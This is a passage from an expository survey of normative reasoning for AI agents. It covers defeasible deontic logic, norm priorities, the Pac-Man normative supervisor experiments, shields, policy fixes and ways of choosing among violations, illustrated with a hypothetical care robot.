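Chisholm's four sentences about Jones cause no trouble in this logic. They become three rules and one fact:

⇒ O(help)

help ⇒ O(tell)

¬help ⇒ O(¬tell)

Fact: ¬help

The rule with the empty condition always applies, so Jones ought to help his neighbours, and he is breaking this duty because he does not help. The rule that requires him to tell them he is coming is discarded, because its condition, "help", isn't a fact. The third rule applies, so he ought not to tell them he is coming. Standard deontic logic has difficulty with this case because it treats conditional duties as formulas that combine with everything else, whereas in defeasible deontic logic a rule has no effect until its condition holds.

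Governatori and colleagues write "a ⇒ O(b ⊗ c)" to mean that b is obligatory if a holds, and that c becomes obligatory if the agent fails to do b. In their example, a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay it with 5 percent interest, or failing that with 10 percent. When this is written as one chained rule, a customer who eventually pays with 10 percent interest has complied with the contract, though less well than by paying on time. The same customer would have broken two rules if designers had written three separate ones.

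The notation thus affects which acts the log records as violations. The chained version suits late payments, where the creditor has agreed to accept interest instead. Separate rules seem better for a robot that pressures a patient and then tells them they may refuse, because the hospital would want a record of the pressure.

### Where rankings come from

Earlier logics of exceptions often built in a preference for the more specific rule. Defeasible logic leaves the ranking to whoever writes the rules. Lawyers have three traditional maxims for ranking conflicting rules: the rule from the higher authority wins (*lex superior*), the more specific rule wins (*lex specialis*), or the later rule wins (*lex posterior*).

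An Australian credit law illustrates the preference for specific rules. It forbids people to engage in credit activities without a licence. Governatori and colleagues encode this as a general ban and a more specific permission for licence holders, and rank the permission above the ban.

For the care robot, *lex superior* favours r2 if the duty to report comes from a statute and the duty of respect from hospital policy. *Lex posterior* favours whichever rule the hospital adopted last, though the order of adoption may have little to do with importance. *Lex specialis* gives no answer because neither rule's condition is narrower than the other's. Many refusals are harmless, and many likely harms involve no refusal. Designers can create a narrower rule by rewriting r2 as "refused, harmLikely ⇒ O(notify)", but they still have to state that it outranks r1, because the prover doesn't compare conditions.

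Sometimes no maxim resolves the conflict. Governatori and colleagues describe a public employer in Italy that may favour women or disabled people in hiring but doesn't have enough posts to do both. If no other law settles the matter, they suggest weighing the two options on the facts of the case and writing the resulting preference into a rule for those facts. The care robot's designers would do much the same when they rank r1 and r2. People do the weighing that Ross described in advance, and the prover only applies the result. John Horty's default logic also lets a program derive priorities from other rules.

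### Instructions that change over time

Norm bases also grow. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, study an assistant that receives a stream of instructions from one person. They use their own inference rules instead of defeasible deontic logic, with the ranking built in. It depends on which instruction came later and which covers a broader range of behaviour. Their example is a woman called Karli, who gives instructions about her medical information. They prove four results:

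- *A later, narrower permission makes an exception to a ban.* After "Do not share my medical records", Karli can allow the assistant to tell her husband about her prescriptions. This also works if the permission covers exactly the same behaviour as the ban.
- *A later ban that is at least as broad cancels a permission.* If Karli first requires the assistant to share her health conditions with her children and later forbids it to share her medical records, the children no longer get the information.
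- *A narrower ban makes an exception to a permission, whichever came first.* The assistant may share her records, but not her prescriptions with her husband.
- *If a ban and a permission overlap only in part, the ban wins in the overlap, whichever came first.* "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband" together mean that the assistant may share the records only when this doesn't upset him.

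A permission prevails over a ban only if it is later than the ban and no broader. This rule is more cautious than the legal maxims. Lawyers usually presume that a later general law leaves an earlier specific one in place, whereas Karli's later general ban cancels the specific instruction about her children. Caution makes sense for private information because nobody can take back a disclosure.

Olson and colleagues tested the rules with SocialBot, an agent that talks to people on Microsoft Teams. They wrote 1,536 short dialogues in which one user states preferences and privacy instructions and another then asks about those preferences. SocialBot answered every question correctly. The test involved only one action, sharing preferences, and the researchers supplied the correct answers. It therefore shows that the program follows the rules, but is weaker evidence of whether people want these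 rules. In one dialogue, Plato forbids SocialBot to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then allows it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is "I can't say", because the ban and the permission overlap only in part. Many people in Plato's position would probably have meant the second instruction as an exception.

Another difficulty is that reissuing a rule unchanged can reverse what the care robot may do. Olson and colleagues measure a rule's breadth by the behaviour it covers, not by its conditions. The robot's two rules cover the same behaviour, notifying the doctor, so neither is narrower and the later one wins. If the hospital adopted the rule about harm last, the robot may call the doctor, but only until the hospital reissues its privacy rule with a new date and the same wording.

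Olson and colleagues also treat every obligation as a permission, because their norms only restrict what the assistant already plans to do. So Karli's "must share" never causes the assistant to share anything. This is adequate for a privacy filter, but it would let the care robot withdraw from every patient.

Their idea of letting designers choose a default for each kind of action could help with forgotten rankings. They recommend forbidding the sharing of sensitive information unless something permits it, and allowing simple acts like walking unless something forbids them. Weak permission in defeasible deontic logic amounts to the second default. Under the first, an unranked conflict would keep the robot from calling the doctor. This would protect the patient's privacy but might put the patient at risk, and the gap in the norm base would be just as hard to notice.

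### Speed

A supervisor has to finish its reasoning before each action. Maher proves that the time needed to derive all the conclusions of a propositional defeasible theory (one without variables) grows only in proportion to the theory's size. Governatori and colleagues prove the same for their version with obligations and permissions. They measure size by counting each occurrence of a basic statement and each rule, so the robot's two facts and two rules have size 8.

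Each time the algorithm establishes a conclusion, it shrinks the theory by deleting that conclusion from the conditions of all the rules that contain it and removing the rules that can no longer apply. Each deletion is permanent, so the total number of deletions can't exceed the number of occurrences of statements in the original theory. The running time therefore grows roughly in proportion to the size of the norm base, rather than to its square.

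Many rival logics are much slower. In default logic, for example, two opposed rules without a ranking each produce a separate set of conclusions, and a cautious reasoner accepts only what holds in every set. Maher notes that finding these shared conclusions is intractable even for very simple rules, because the number of sets can grow exponentially. Defeasible logic avoids this search by letting the two rules block each other, which is also what produces the silent permission.

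The result doesn't extend to rules with variables. "If a patient refuses a drug, do not tell any member of staff" stands for a separate rule for each combination of patient, drug and staff member. A hospital with 200 patients, 300 drugs and 50 staff would need 3 million rules. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) studies a variant of the logic designed for large data sets and likewise finds that reasoning takes linear time without variables and exponential time in general. The Pac-Man supervisor avoids this growth by generating range rules only for the current cell.

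### What a ranking can't express

The superiority relation shows that r2 beats r1, but not by how much. The number of rules on each side doesn't matter either. Ten applicable rules in favour of calling the doctor can't defeat one applicable rule against it if none of the ten outranks it, and a single applicable rule that outranks fifty opposing rules defeats them all.

The logic has no probabilities. If the threshold for "harmLikely" is a 5 percent chance of hospital admission, an estimate of 4.9 percent leads to the same conclusions as zero, and 5.1 percent to the same conclusions as certainty. Defeasible rules state what typically holds but not how often, so doubt doesn't accumulate along a chain of inferences. If the prover reaches "harmLikely" through five defeasible rules, each right 90 percent of the time with independent errors, all five are right only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵),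 yet the prover applies r2 as if "harmLikely" were certain.

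## Filtering a learned policy's actions

The supervisor that Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori developed, mainly at TU Wien in Vienna, uses the prover's conclusions to filter the agent's actions. It sits between the part of the agent that works out the current situation and the policy that picks the next action.

### One move in detail

Pac-Man earns 10 points for each food pellet, 200 for eating a scared ghost and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point per move, and 500 if a ghost catches it. The learned policy's estimate for each move is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to a ghost.

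Take the earlier position, with Pac-Man in cell (2, 3) and a scared ghost at (2, 5). Suppose that the policy's estimates are 620 for north, 540 for east, 535 for stopping, and 500 each for south and west. The agent then goes through these steps:

1. The localization module sends the supervisor the current state and the five available moves.
2. The translators turn this into facts and rules, and SPINdle derives everything that follows. Here it proves O(¬North). For the other four moves it proves neither a duty nor a ban, which makes them weakly permitted.
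3. The supervisor ignores conclusions that aren't about an available move and deletes north from the list. If SPINdle had proved a duty to make one particular move, only that move would have stayed on the list.
4. The policy picks the highest estimate among the remaining four moves, so Pac-Man goes east.

If the list is empty, or SPINdle fails to return a full set of conclusions, the supervisor scores the moves to find the least bad one. The filter doesn't change the policy's choice when its highest-ranked move complies with the norms.

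On an ordinary laptop, SPINdle averaged 1.1 milliseconds per decision, with a worst case of 97 milliseconds. When no move complied, scoring the moves took 45.6 milliseconds on average and 114 at most. That is fast enough for Pac-Man, but Neufeld and colleagues call the overhead substantial. The agent has to query the supervisor before every action, and larger environments and norm bases would make each query slower.

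### The Pac-Man results

The main experiments, from 2022, used a maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts that wander at random. Each agent trained on 250 games and then played 1,000 test games. The "safe" policy came from a learning algorithm that doesn't distinguish scared ghosts from ordinary ones, so the policy avoids both. The "hungry" policy learned to hunt scared ghosts for points. The "vegan" norm base forbids eating ghosts.

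| Policy | Norm base | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | None | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.067 |
| Safe | Vegan | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.020 |
| Hungry | None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.740 |
| Hungry | Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |

The filter cut the hungry policy's ghost-eating by about 98 percent without affecting how often it won. The average score fell by 398 points, about 340 of which came from the ghosts it no longer ate (1.7 ghosts × 200 points). Noothigattu and colleagues had earlier trained an agent to follow the ban itself, and it ate 0.03 ghosts per game and scored an average of 1,268.5 over 100 games. The filter did about as well, and it uses a rule that people can read and replace.

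The filtered hungry agent did even better in the first tests, which Neufeld and colleagues published in 2021, eating no ghosts. But those tests covered only 100 games and could easily have missed rare violations. At the later rate, the agent would be expected to eat about four ghosts in 100 games.

A compliance figure also depends on the policy being filtered. In the "vegetarian" version of the game, which protects only blue ghosts, an agent trained on 100 games ate one blue ghost in 100 test games. An agent trained on 250 games, with the same norm base, ate none in 1,000. Neufeld and colleagues think the better-trained agent had probably learned to avoid risky places, such as a dead end with no food. They found the weaker agent more useful for discovering gaps in the norm base, which suggests testing a supervisor with bad policies as well as good ones.

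These early results came from a simple linear policy, a game with perfect information, and a norm base with no real conflict of duties. Later researchers have mostly worked on the failures seen in the same experiments.

### When the filter blocks the best move

Pac-Man can eat a ghost only after eating a power pellet, so keeping it away from power pellets guarantees compliance. Neufeld and colleagues tried this with a "cautious" norm base that forbids Pac-Man from entering cells that contain the pellets. The hungry agent ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9 percent of its games, and its average score fell to 28.

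The agent can still win under the ban, because clearing the maze requires eating only the food pellets. Its best score was 1,340 points, close to the 1,370 that Neufeld and colleagues give as the maximum without eating ghosts. They found two reasons for the losses but didn't measure how many losses each one caused.

The forbidden cells act as walls. They create four more places where a ghost can corner Pac-Man, and the supervisor blocks it from escaping by eating the power pellet, even when the alternative is losing the game. The policy also keeps ranking moves as if the blocked one were still available. When the filter removes the best move, the second-best may be to stop. Pac-Man then stands still until the ghosts' movements change the ranking, and sometimes a ghost catches it before that happens.

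It may seem odd that stopping would rank second, since it achieves nothing. The reason lies in how a policy like this values actions. Suppose a care robot earns 100 points for delivering medicine and loses 1 point per step. It stands at the door of a lounge, three steps from the patient's room. A detour would take nine steps. After training, the hospital forbids robots to enter the lounge during visiting hours. The policy's estimates are still the old ones:

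- Going forward is worth 100 − 3 = 97.
- Waiting is worth 100 − 4 = 96, because the estimate assumes that the robot will wait one step and then go forward.
- Stepping back towards the detour is worth 100 − 5 = 95, because the estimate assumes that the robot will come back and cross the lounge.

The filter removes the first option, so the robot waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it waits again, and it may well keep waiting until visiting hours end, with no violations in the log. The detour's true value was 100 − 9 = 91, far more than that of waiting all afternoon, but the policy's estimates don't reflect this because it learned them without the ban.

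The main advantage of a separate supervisor was supposed to be that its norm base could be replaced without retraining the agent. A new ban does take effect immediately, but the agent may become much worse at its job, especially if the ban blocks an action that the policy often relies on. The vegan norm rarely does this, since Pac-Man can win without hunting ghosts.

An "over-cautious" norm base fails in a simpler way. It forbids Pac-Man from entering regions of 3 by 4 cells around the power pellets. These regions also contain food that Pac-Man must eat to win, so it lost every game. Whether that counts as a fault depends on the norm. A hospital would presumably prefer that its robot fail at a delivery than, for example, enter an isolation ward, but it would also want to find out about the conflict before a patient missed a dose.

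### Permissions that follow a violation

Neufeld and colleagues also tested norms that relax after a breach. Under the "all-or-nothing" norm base, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but once it has eaten one, it may eat any others. Under the "switch" version, it may then eat only ghosts of the same colour as the first.

In 1,000 games, the all-or-nothing agent committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts, 42 of them with permission. The switch agent committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts. The ordinary vegan agent had eaten only 43 in the same number of games. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the increase in violations to the extra points the agent could collect from ghosts after a first violation. They say these points influenced the learner, and the agent got into more situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost.

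This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The increases were 12 and 14, and with counts of around 50, two runs often differ by 10 or so by chance. If the explanation is right, the policy was also still learning from rewards earned under the supervisor, so this wasn't a test of a fixed policy behind a filter.

A care robot that is still learning could gain from breaking the ban on pressing a patient if the hospital then let it keep reminding the patient all evening. Filtering the robot's actions does not remove the reward for that breach. Neufeld and colleagues suggest withholding rewards for outcomes that result from a violation. Alcaraz studies a similar problem, called "norm avoidance", and one proposed remedy is a training signal that registers when the agent itself was responsible for a norm's defeat.

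### Permitted steps into a trap

Most of the violations under the plain vegan norm occurred because the supervisor checks one move at a time. A series of permitted moves can therefore end in a position where every move breaks the norm.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that a forced violation can happen in only two kinds of position. Pac-Man is either in a corridor or corner with a scared ghost on each side, or in a dead end with a ghost at the only exit. If Pac-Man has three or more ways out, two ghosts can't block them all. In the violation reports, nearly all forced violations were of the first kind. The dead end occurred only once in 2,000 games.

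An agent whose every action is legal can still reach a state where no legal action is left. For example, nothing in the norm base discourages Pac-Man from eating a power pellet in a corridor while ghosts approach from both ends. Similarly, no rule forbids a care robot from letting its battery run down, but if a patient then refuses a blood thinner, the robot can't call the doctor.

Designers can add a rule against each trap they know about. With well-trained agents, the "danger zone" rules for the vegetarian game did not reduce Pac-Man's win rate, which was 90.1 percent with the rules and 89.3 percent without them. The cautious and over-cautious norm bases use the same technique with differently drawn zones, and Pac-Man lost most or all of its games under them. The harm a hand-drawn zone does to performance can therefore range from none to complete failure, and it is hard to predict without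 running the agent. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that designers may not always be able to write workable rules like these, and say that a mechanism for planning ahead would be desirable.

### Shields

Safety researchers had already developed *shields*, filters that account for an action's later consequences (e.g. Alshiekh et al., 2018). A shield keeps an agent out of unsafe states, and engineers compute it before the agent starts operating. They write the safety requirement in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. A program then builds the shield from this requirement and a model of how the environment can respond to each action.

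The program first marks every state that violates the requirement. It then works backwards, marking every state from which the agent can't guarantee that it will avoid the states already marked, and repeats this step until it finds no more. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. In Pac-Man, the program would first mark the position between two scared ghosts, then the positions that make it unavoidable, and so on back to the moment before Pac-Man eats the power pellet.

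This guarantee can greatly restrict the agent. A strict shield for the vegan norm would have to keep Pac-Man away from a power pellet whenever the ghosts could trap it while they are still scared, however unlikely that is. Depending on the maze, the shield might behave much like the cautious norm base. Probabilistic shields, such as those of Jansen and colleagues (2020), allow a small risk instead.

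Neufeld and colleagues emphasise two other differences. First, their supervisor works out which actions comply while the agent is running, so a change to the norm base applies from the next action, whereas a shield has to be recomputed. Second, linear temporal logic can't properly express duties that arise from a breach. Suppose an engineer specifies that the care robot must never press a patient, and that if it does, it must tell them that refusing is allowed. If these requirements are written as "always not press" and "always, if press, then tell", the second adds nothing, because any sequence of events that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Once the robot has pressed someone, it has failed the specification, whether or not it then tells them. In defeasible deontic logic, the second duty still applies after the robot has violated the first.

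The two approaches overlap to some extent. In a dissertation, Neufeld calls the supervisor's filter "Online Compliance Checking" and also gives a method for producing temporal-logic specifications that reflect the constraints of certain normative systems. For norms of that kind, a hospital could in principle have both explicit rules and a shield that looks ahead.

### Policy fixes

*ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) introduces the *policy fix*, a temporary change to a learned policy, planned several steps ahead. Its example is a self-driving car that obeys every traffic rule but still overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. If the car's makers add a norm against this, the car needs to follow it before anyone has had time to retrain the policy.

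They use answer set programming, in which a programmer describes the possible choices and the conditions on a solution, and a solver searches for combinations that meet those conditions. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) had already shown how to write norms in this form using *weak constraints*, which a solution may break for a penalty. Their Pac-Man agents performed about as well as those in related work.

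A policy fix has two aims, in strict order. The more important is to minimise violations in the worst case. For a candidate policy π′, this can be written as

W(π′) = max over σ of Σ p(sₜ)

where σ ranges over every course of events that could follow if the agent adopts π′, and p(sₜ) is the penalty for a violation in the state at time t. The planner looks for the policy with the smallest W. If several are equally good, it prefers the one that stays closest to the original policy's ranking of actions. A fix therefore departs from the learned policy as far as compliance requires, and no further.

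Suppose the learned policy ranks north as Pac-Man's best move, but going north could lead to one violation within the next four steps if the ghosts move in an unlucky way. East ranks lower but can't lead to any violations in those steps. The planner chooses east, even if the unlucky sequence has only a 1 percent chance, because W doesn't account for probability. Adam and Eiter also define a *utility-based* fix, which subtracts the violation penalty from the expected reward instead of putting compliance first. They used this version in their tests so that the agent wouldn't get stuck when no fully compliant plan existed, and generally set the penalties higher than the rewards.

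Finding a plan that works however the environment behaves is extremely hard in general. Adam and Eiter therefore plan only k steps ahead, usually carry out just the first step, and then plan again. Their planner can also ignore everything outside a window of radius r around the agent. They point out that the supervisor of Neufeld and colleagues amounts to the case k = 1 with a radius greater than 2, so comparing k = 1 with larger values shows what planning further ahead adds to a filter.

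### What foresight adds

One of the tests was a grid game called Gardener. The agent has to reach a target quickly, and kills any plant or frog whose cell it enters. Its policy learned only to be quick, and Adam and Eiter then imposed a duty not to kill. These are the averages on grids of 100 by 100 cells with 250 plants and 250 randomly moving frogs, using a window of radius 3:

| Steps planned ahead | Plants killed | Frogs killed | Average time per step |
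|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 4.00 | 2.80 | 47 ms |
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.24 | 284 ms |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.14 | 297 ms |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 469 ms |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1,438 ms |

Looking one step ahead prevented about half of the deaths, and looking four steps ahead prevented about half of the rest. Going from four steps to six tripled the computing time and prevented few further deaths. Widening the window to radius 5 at six steps prevented no more deaths than the smaller window, and each decision took 6.5 seconds, with 55 seconds for the first. Without frogs, the planner was much faster because it didn't have to allow for random movement. On grids with 1,000 plants and no frogs, looking six steps ahead with radius 5 cut the number of plants killed from 11.2 to 2.7 and took 0.4 seconds per step.

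The agent in Gardener could easily have ended up walking back and forth in front of a plant. Adam and Eiter guard against this by penalising plans that return to an earlier state and adding a reward for reaching the target.

In Pac-Man, planning further ahead made less difference to compliance, because a one-step filter already prevents nearly all violations, but it helped more with winning. On a large maze with four ghosts, the unrestricted hungry policy ate 2.28 ghosts per game and won 81 percent of its games. With a window of radius 5, planning one step ahead cut this to 0.09 ghosts but also reduced wins to 78 percent. Planning six steps ahead cut it to 0.03 ghosts and raised wins to 88 percent, above the unrestricted policy's rate. The planner probably also steered Pac-Man away from positions where ordinary ghosts could corner it, though Adam and Eiter don't test this. Each fix took no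 more than 54 milliseconds on average.

They also tested the method outside games, on a simulated network router that can store 18 packets of data. One norm forbade keeping low-priority news for more than 10 time steps. Another forbade deleting government content less than 20 steps old. The router's original policy was a standard hand-written rule that discards whatever has gone unused longest, so the planner was correcting a rule rather than a trained agent. Across five scenarios, violations of the news norm fell from 5,290 to 370, and violations of the government norm fell from 287 to 88. All 88 occurred in a single scenario, where so much government content arrived that the router could not store it all, and no plan could have avoided every violation.

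### Fixes for deep networks

The original method used a table of values for each state and action, which is impractical for large environments. In *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025) extended policy fixes to neural-network policies and tested two versions. One applies fixes to the network's decisions, as before. The other, called OFTEN-DEEPRL, builds the fixes into the policy itself and runs the planner during training.

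Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, compare these results with their own. The maze had 5 by 18 cells and 55 food pellets. It was smaller than the 2022 maze, so ghosts were harder to avoid. Agents trained there without norms committed about 3.7 vegan violations per game, compared with 0.19 with policy fixes and 0.06 with OFTEN-DEEPRL. Agents using either method won nearly 90 percent of their games.

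The two methods differed more under the vegetarian norm. The agent won 74 percent of games with policy fixes and 88 percent with OFTEN-DEEPRL, and violations were rare with both (0.05 and 0.03 per game, respectively). This fits the idea that a policy that has learned from its corrections performs better than one that keeps proposing moves it can't make, but two win rates from one small maze can't establish that. Networks trained with penalties for violations had even fewer violations under the vegan norm, less than 0.01 per game.

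Policy fixes need a hand-written abstract model of the environment. For Pac-Man, the model consists of a few rules about how ghosts move. For a care robot, it would have to include how patients react to reminders, how quickly doctors answer, and how likely the telephone is to be in use, and the quality of a plan depends on these assumptions. The one-step supervisor needs much less because it only has to determine what each action counts as now.

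Both versions are also limited to *maintenance obligations*, which the agent must satisfy at every moment, such as never pressing a patient who has refused. They do not cover duties with a deadline, such as calling the doctor within an hour. The robot can go 59 minutes without calling and still be in compliance, and a planner that looks six steps ahead may not account for the deadline until it is too late to reach the doctor.

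## Choosing when every action breaks a duty

Planning ahead reduces forced violations but can't eliminate them, as the overloaded router showed. When no permitted action is left, a supervisor must choose among forbidden ones. Neufeld and colleagues do this by counting rules. Other researchers give duties weights or put them in a strict order, and these methods can pick different actions in the same situation.

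### The lesser-evil score

Once the filter has removed every action, the supervisor tests each one as if it were a duty:

1. It adds the duty to perform the action to the facts, for example O(North).
2. SPINdle runs again. Any applicable rule that forbids the action is now defeated, because a fact contradicts its conclusion.
3. The supervisor ignores SPINdle's conclusions and reads its inference log. The action's score is the number of rules applied minus the number defeated. Rules whose conditions fail don't count.
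4. After scoring every action, the supervisor passes the one with the highest score to the policy.

If n rules are applicable and the added duty defeats d of them, the score is (n − d) − d = n − 2d. The highest-scoring action is therefore the one whose added duty defeats the fewest rules, unless that duty makes further rules applicable.

Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Mīmāṃsā, an Indian school of philosophy that interprets the commands in the Vedas, Hinduism's oldest sacred texts. The seventh-century writer Kumārila, one of the school's two most significant commentators according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. *When Texts Clash* explains that Mīmāṃsā authors settled such conflicts by interpretation, without drawing on any other source of knowledge.

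Counting rules seems reasonable for commands that share one sacred source. It also works for Pac-Man, where each defeated rule roughly corresponds to a ghost at risk. It works less well when some duties matter much more than others.

### Count, weight and strict order

Suppose the care robot's patient refuses a blood thinner late in the evening. The robot has one serious duty, to tell the doctor about likely harm. It also has three minor duties: not to pressure the patient, not to tell anyone about the refusal, and not to call the doctor after ten.

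The designers have written all four duties as bans, as in the Pac-Man norm base. The grave duty needs two rules, one against reminding and one against withdrawing, because both actions leave the doctor uninformed. Each minor duty needs one. All five rules apply, and together they forbid all three actions. A superiority relation can't resolve the conflict, because bans on different actions don't have opposite conclusions.

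| Action | Duties broken | Lesser-evil score | Weighted sum (grave 5, minor 1) | Strict order (grave, minor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind again | Grave duty, no pressing | 3 − 2 = 1 | 6 | (1, 1) |
| Withdraw | Grave duty | 4 − 1 = 3 | 5 | (1, 0) |
| Call the doctor | No telling, no late calls | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 | (0, 2) |
| **Choice** | | **Withdraw** | **Call** | **Call** |

If the robot minimises the number of duties it breaks, it withdraws, because that is the only action that breaks just one duty, though a grave one. If it minimises their total weight, it calls as long as the grave duty weighs more than the two minor ones combined. If the designers had given each minor duty a weight of 3, the total would be 6 for calling and 5 for withdrawing, and the robot would withdraw.

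A lexicographic order, the kind used in rulebooks for self-driving cars, ranks actions by their grave breaches first and uses minor ones only to break ties. Avoiding minor breaches, however many, can therefore never justify a grave one. This is reassuring when the grave breach involves a blood thinner, but implausible if the "grave" duty covers some fairly mild harms.

The count also depends on how the designers divide the duties into rules. Suppose they replace the grave duty with two, one to report the missed dose and one to report the likely harm. One telephone call fulfils both, so the robot has to do the same thing as before. But withdrawing now defeats two rules and scores 5 − 2 = 3. Calling also scores 5 − 2 = 3, so the two tie. If the designers divide the duty into three, calling wins by 5 to 3. A weighted sum has the same problem unless the designers also divide the duty's weight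 among the new rules. The strict order still picks calling, though dividing a minor duty could affect how it breaks ties.

A hospital that used the lesser-evil score would therefore need a standard for what counts as one rule. Such a standard would be hard to enforce because experts encode the same legal text so differently.

### Doing the forbidden thing in the right way

A contrary-to-duty obligation can specify how an agent must carry out a forbidden act. In James Forrester's 1984 example, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Smith does murder Jones, so the sensible conclusion is that he ought to do it gently. Standard deontic logic wrongly gives Smith a duty to murder Jones as well as a duty not to, because murdering gently is still murdering, and in this logic whatever follows from an obligatory act is also obligatory.

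Neufeld and colleagues tested a similar rule in a "passive vegan" norm base, which keeps the ban on eating ghosts but requires Pac-Man to stay where it is whenever it breaks the ban. They used a game position from their violation reports, with one scared ghost directly to the east and another around a corner to the northwest. Moving east, moving west and stopping all counted as eating a ghost. With the new rule, the supervisor recommended only stopping, because moving would break two rules instead of one. The supervisor would still report a violation.

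To get this result, they had to add rules running from a move to its consequence, so that an assumed duty to go north implies a duty to eat the ghost, and rank these rules above the ban on eating. The test covers a single position, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how often it succeeds. The rule also works only because "stop" is on Pac-Man's list of actions. A care robot can't follow the rule "if you remind the patient again, do it quietly" unless its list distinguishes quiet reminders from loud ones.

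Rules that say what to do once a duty is broken differ from exceptions, because the violation still counts. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) illustrates the difference with a standard example. A cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. The seaside rule is an exception, so a fence there breaks no rule and can be any colour. The white-fence rule only limits the damage, so a white fence inland is still a violation. Encoding that rule as "there may be a fence if it is white" would weaken the original ban.

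Weights handle part of this automatically. Suppose pressing a patient carries a penalty of 4, and failing to tell the patient afterwards that refusing is allowed adds 1. Pressing and then telling the patient totals 4, while pressing and staying silent totals 5. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) point out in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* that any positive weights give this order, but that designers must choose the weights with care once several norms interact. For example, if breaking a rule against talking to patients at night carries a penalty of 2, telling the patient brings the total to 6, so a robot that has pressed someone will not mention the right to refuse.

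### Paying to suspend a norm

When outcomes are uncertain, an agent has to compare a certain breach of one duty with a possible breach of another. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, do this for a simulated robot vacuum cleaner with four weighted norms:

- Keep all rooms clean (weight 1).
- Don't talk to people while they are speaking (5).
- Avoid damage to yourself (200).
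- Don't injure people or allow them to be injured (40,000).

An ordinary planner would look for the policy most likely to satisfy every norm forever. But a person in the house keeps making messes, so the chance of always having clean rooms is zero whatever the robot does, and the planner can't tell a diligent robot from an idle one. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the robot suspend any norm for one time step at a cost equal to its weight. The robot then looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost:

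cost = Σ 0.99ᵗ × (weights of the norms suspended at step t)

The factor of 0.99 makes later breaches count slightly less. In the simplest test, the robot occasionally suspends its cleaning duty to recharge, because a flat battery would stop it from cleaning permanently.

In another test, there is broken glass on the floor. Vacuuming it up damages the robot, which carries a penalty of 200. Leaving it for one step carries an expected penalty of 5,001, made up of 1 for the dirty floor and 40,000 × 0.125 for the one-in-eight chance that the person walks in. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass. With these weights, leaving the glass for one step would have the lower penalty only if the chance of someone walking in were below about 0.5 percent. If avoiding injury strictly outranked avoiding damage, the robot would accept the damage however small that chance was.

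In the last test, the robot can warn the person, who is on the telephone. There is an 80 percent chance that the call is still going on when the robot arrives, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The robot then leaves the glass where it is forever, which adds a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot warns the person and doesn't vacuum.

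That decision depends heavily on the discount factor. If it is 0.995 instead of 0.99, a permanently dirty floor carries a penalty of 200 and warning carries a total penalty of 203.98, so the robot should vacuum up the glass and damage itself. The weights are the same, so nobody reviewing the list of norms would see why the robot's priorities had changed. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable. They also note that the time and memory their method needs grow exponentially with the number of norms, and that it assumes the robot knows the probability of every outcome.

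### Weights and levels together

Designers don't have to choose between weights and a strict order. In answer set programming, each weak constraint can have both a weight and a level. Two of the care robot's duties might look like this:

:~ -O(inform). [1:3]

:~ -O(keepSecret). [1:2]

In Hatschka and colleagues' encoding, the agent does whatever a solution makes obligatory. If it can't fulfil two duties at once, the solution has to drop one. The first line sets a penalty of weight 1 at level 3 for dropping the duty to inform the doctor. The solver minimises the total weight at the highest level first, then moves down, so duties on different levels are strictly ordered. Within a level, the solver adds the weights, so designers can make three duties of weight 1 together equal one of weight 3.

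Hatschka and colleagues tried this on Pac-Man with a "weak vegan" norm base. The most important rule forbids eating the blue ghost. A lower-ranked rule forbids eating the orange one unless Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost, and another requires Pac-Man to stop for one move after eating a ghost. In 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate about 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones. When both ghosts had equal protection, it ate about 13 blue and 18 orange. The ranking apparently moved most of the unavoidable harm onto the less protected ghost, as designers would want. Not all 43 orange ghosts were violations, though, because the rules allowed Pac-Man to eat some of them.

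They also report that their version outperformed the original supervisor, with fewer ghosts eaten and shorter running times. Under the vegan norms it was clearly faster, averaging 6.7 seconds against 10.1. The evidence for better compliance is weaker, because the drop from 43 ghosts to 31 in 1,000 games could easily be chance. For the vegetarian norms, they compare their version with the original supervisor's early run of 100 games, not the longer run in which Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts.

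Some duties are awkward to write this way. Hatschka and colleagues give the example "See to it that the child stays dry". The agent must avoid splashing the child and may also have to keep the child indoors when rain is coming. Their method also makes every pair of duties comparable, even when there is no good reason to compare them.

### Counting violations under uncertainty

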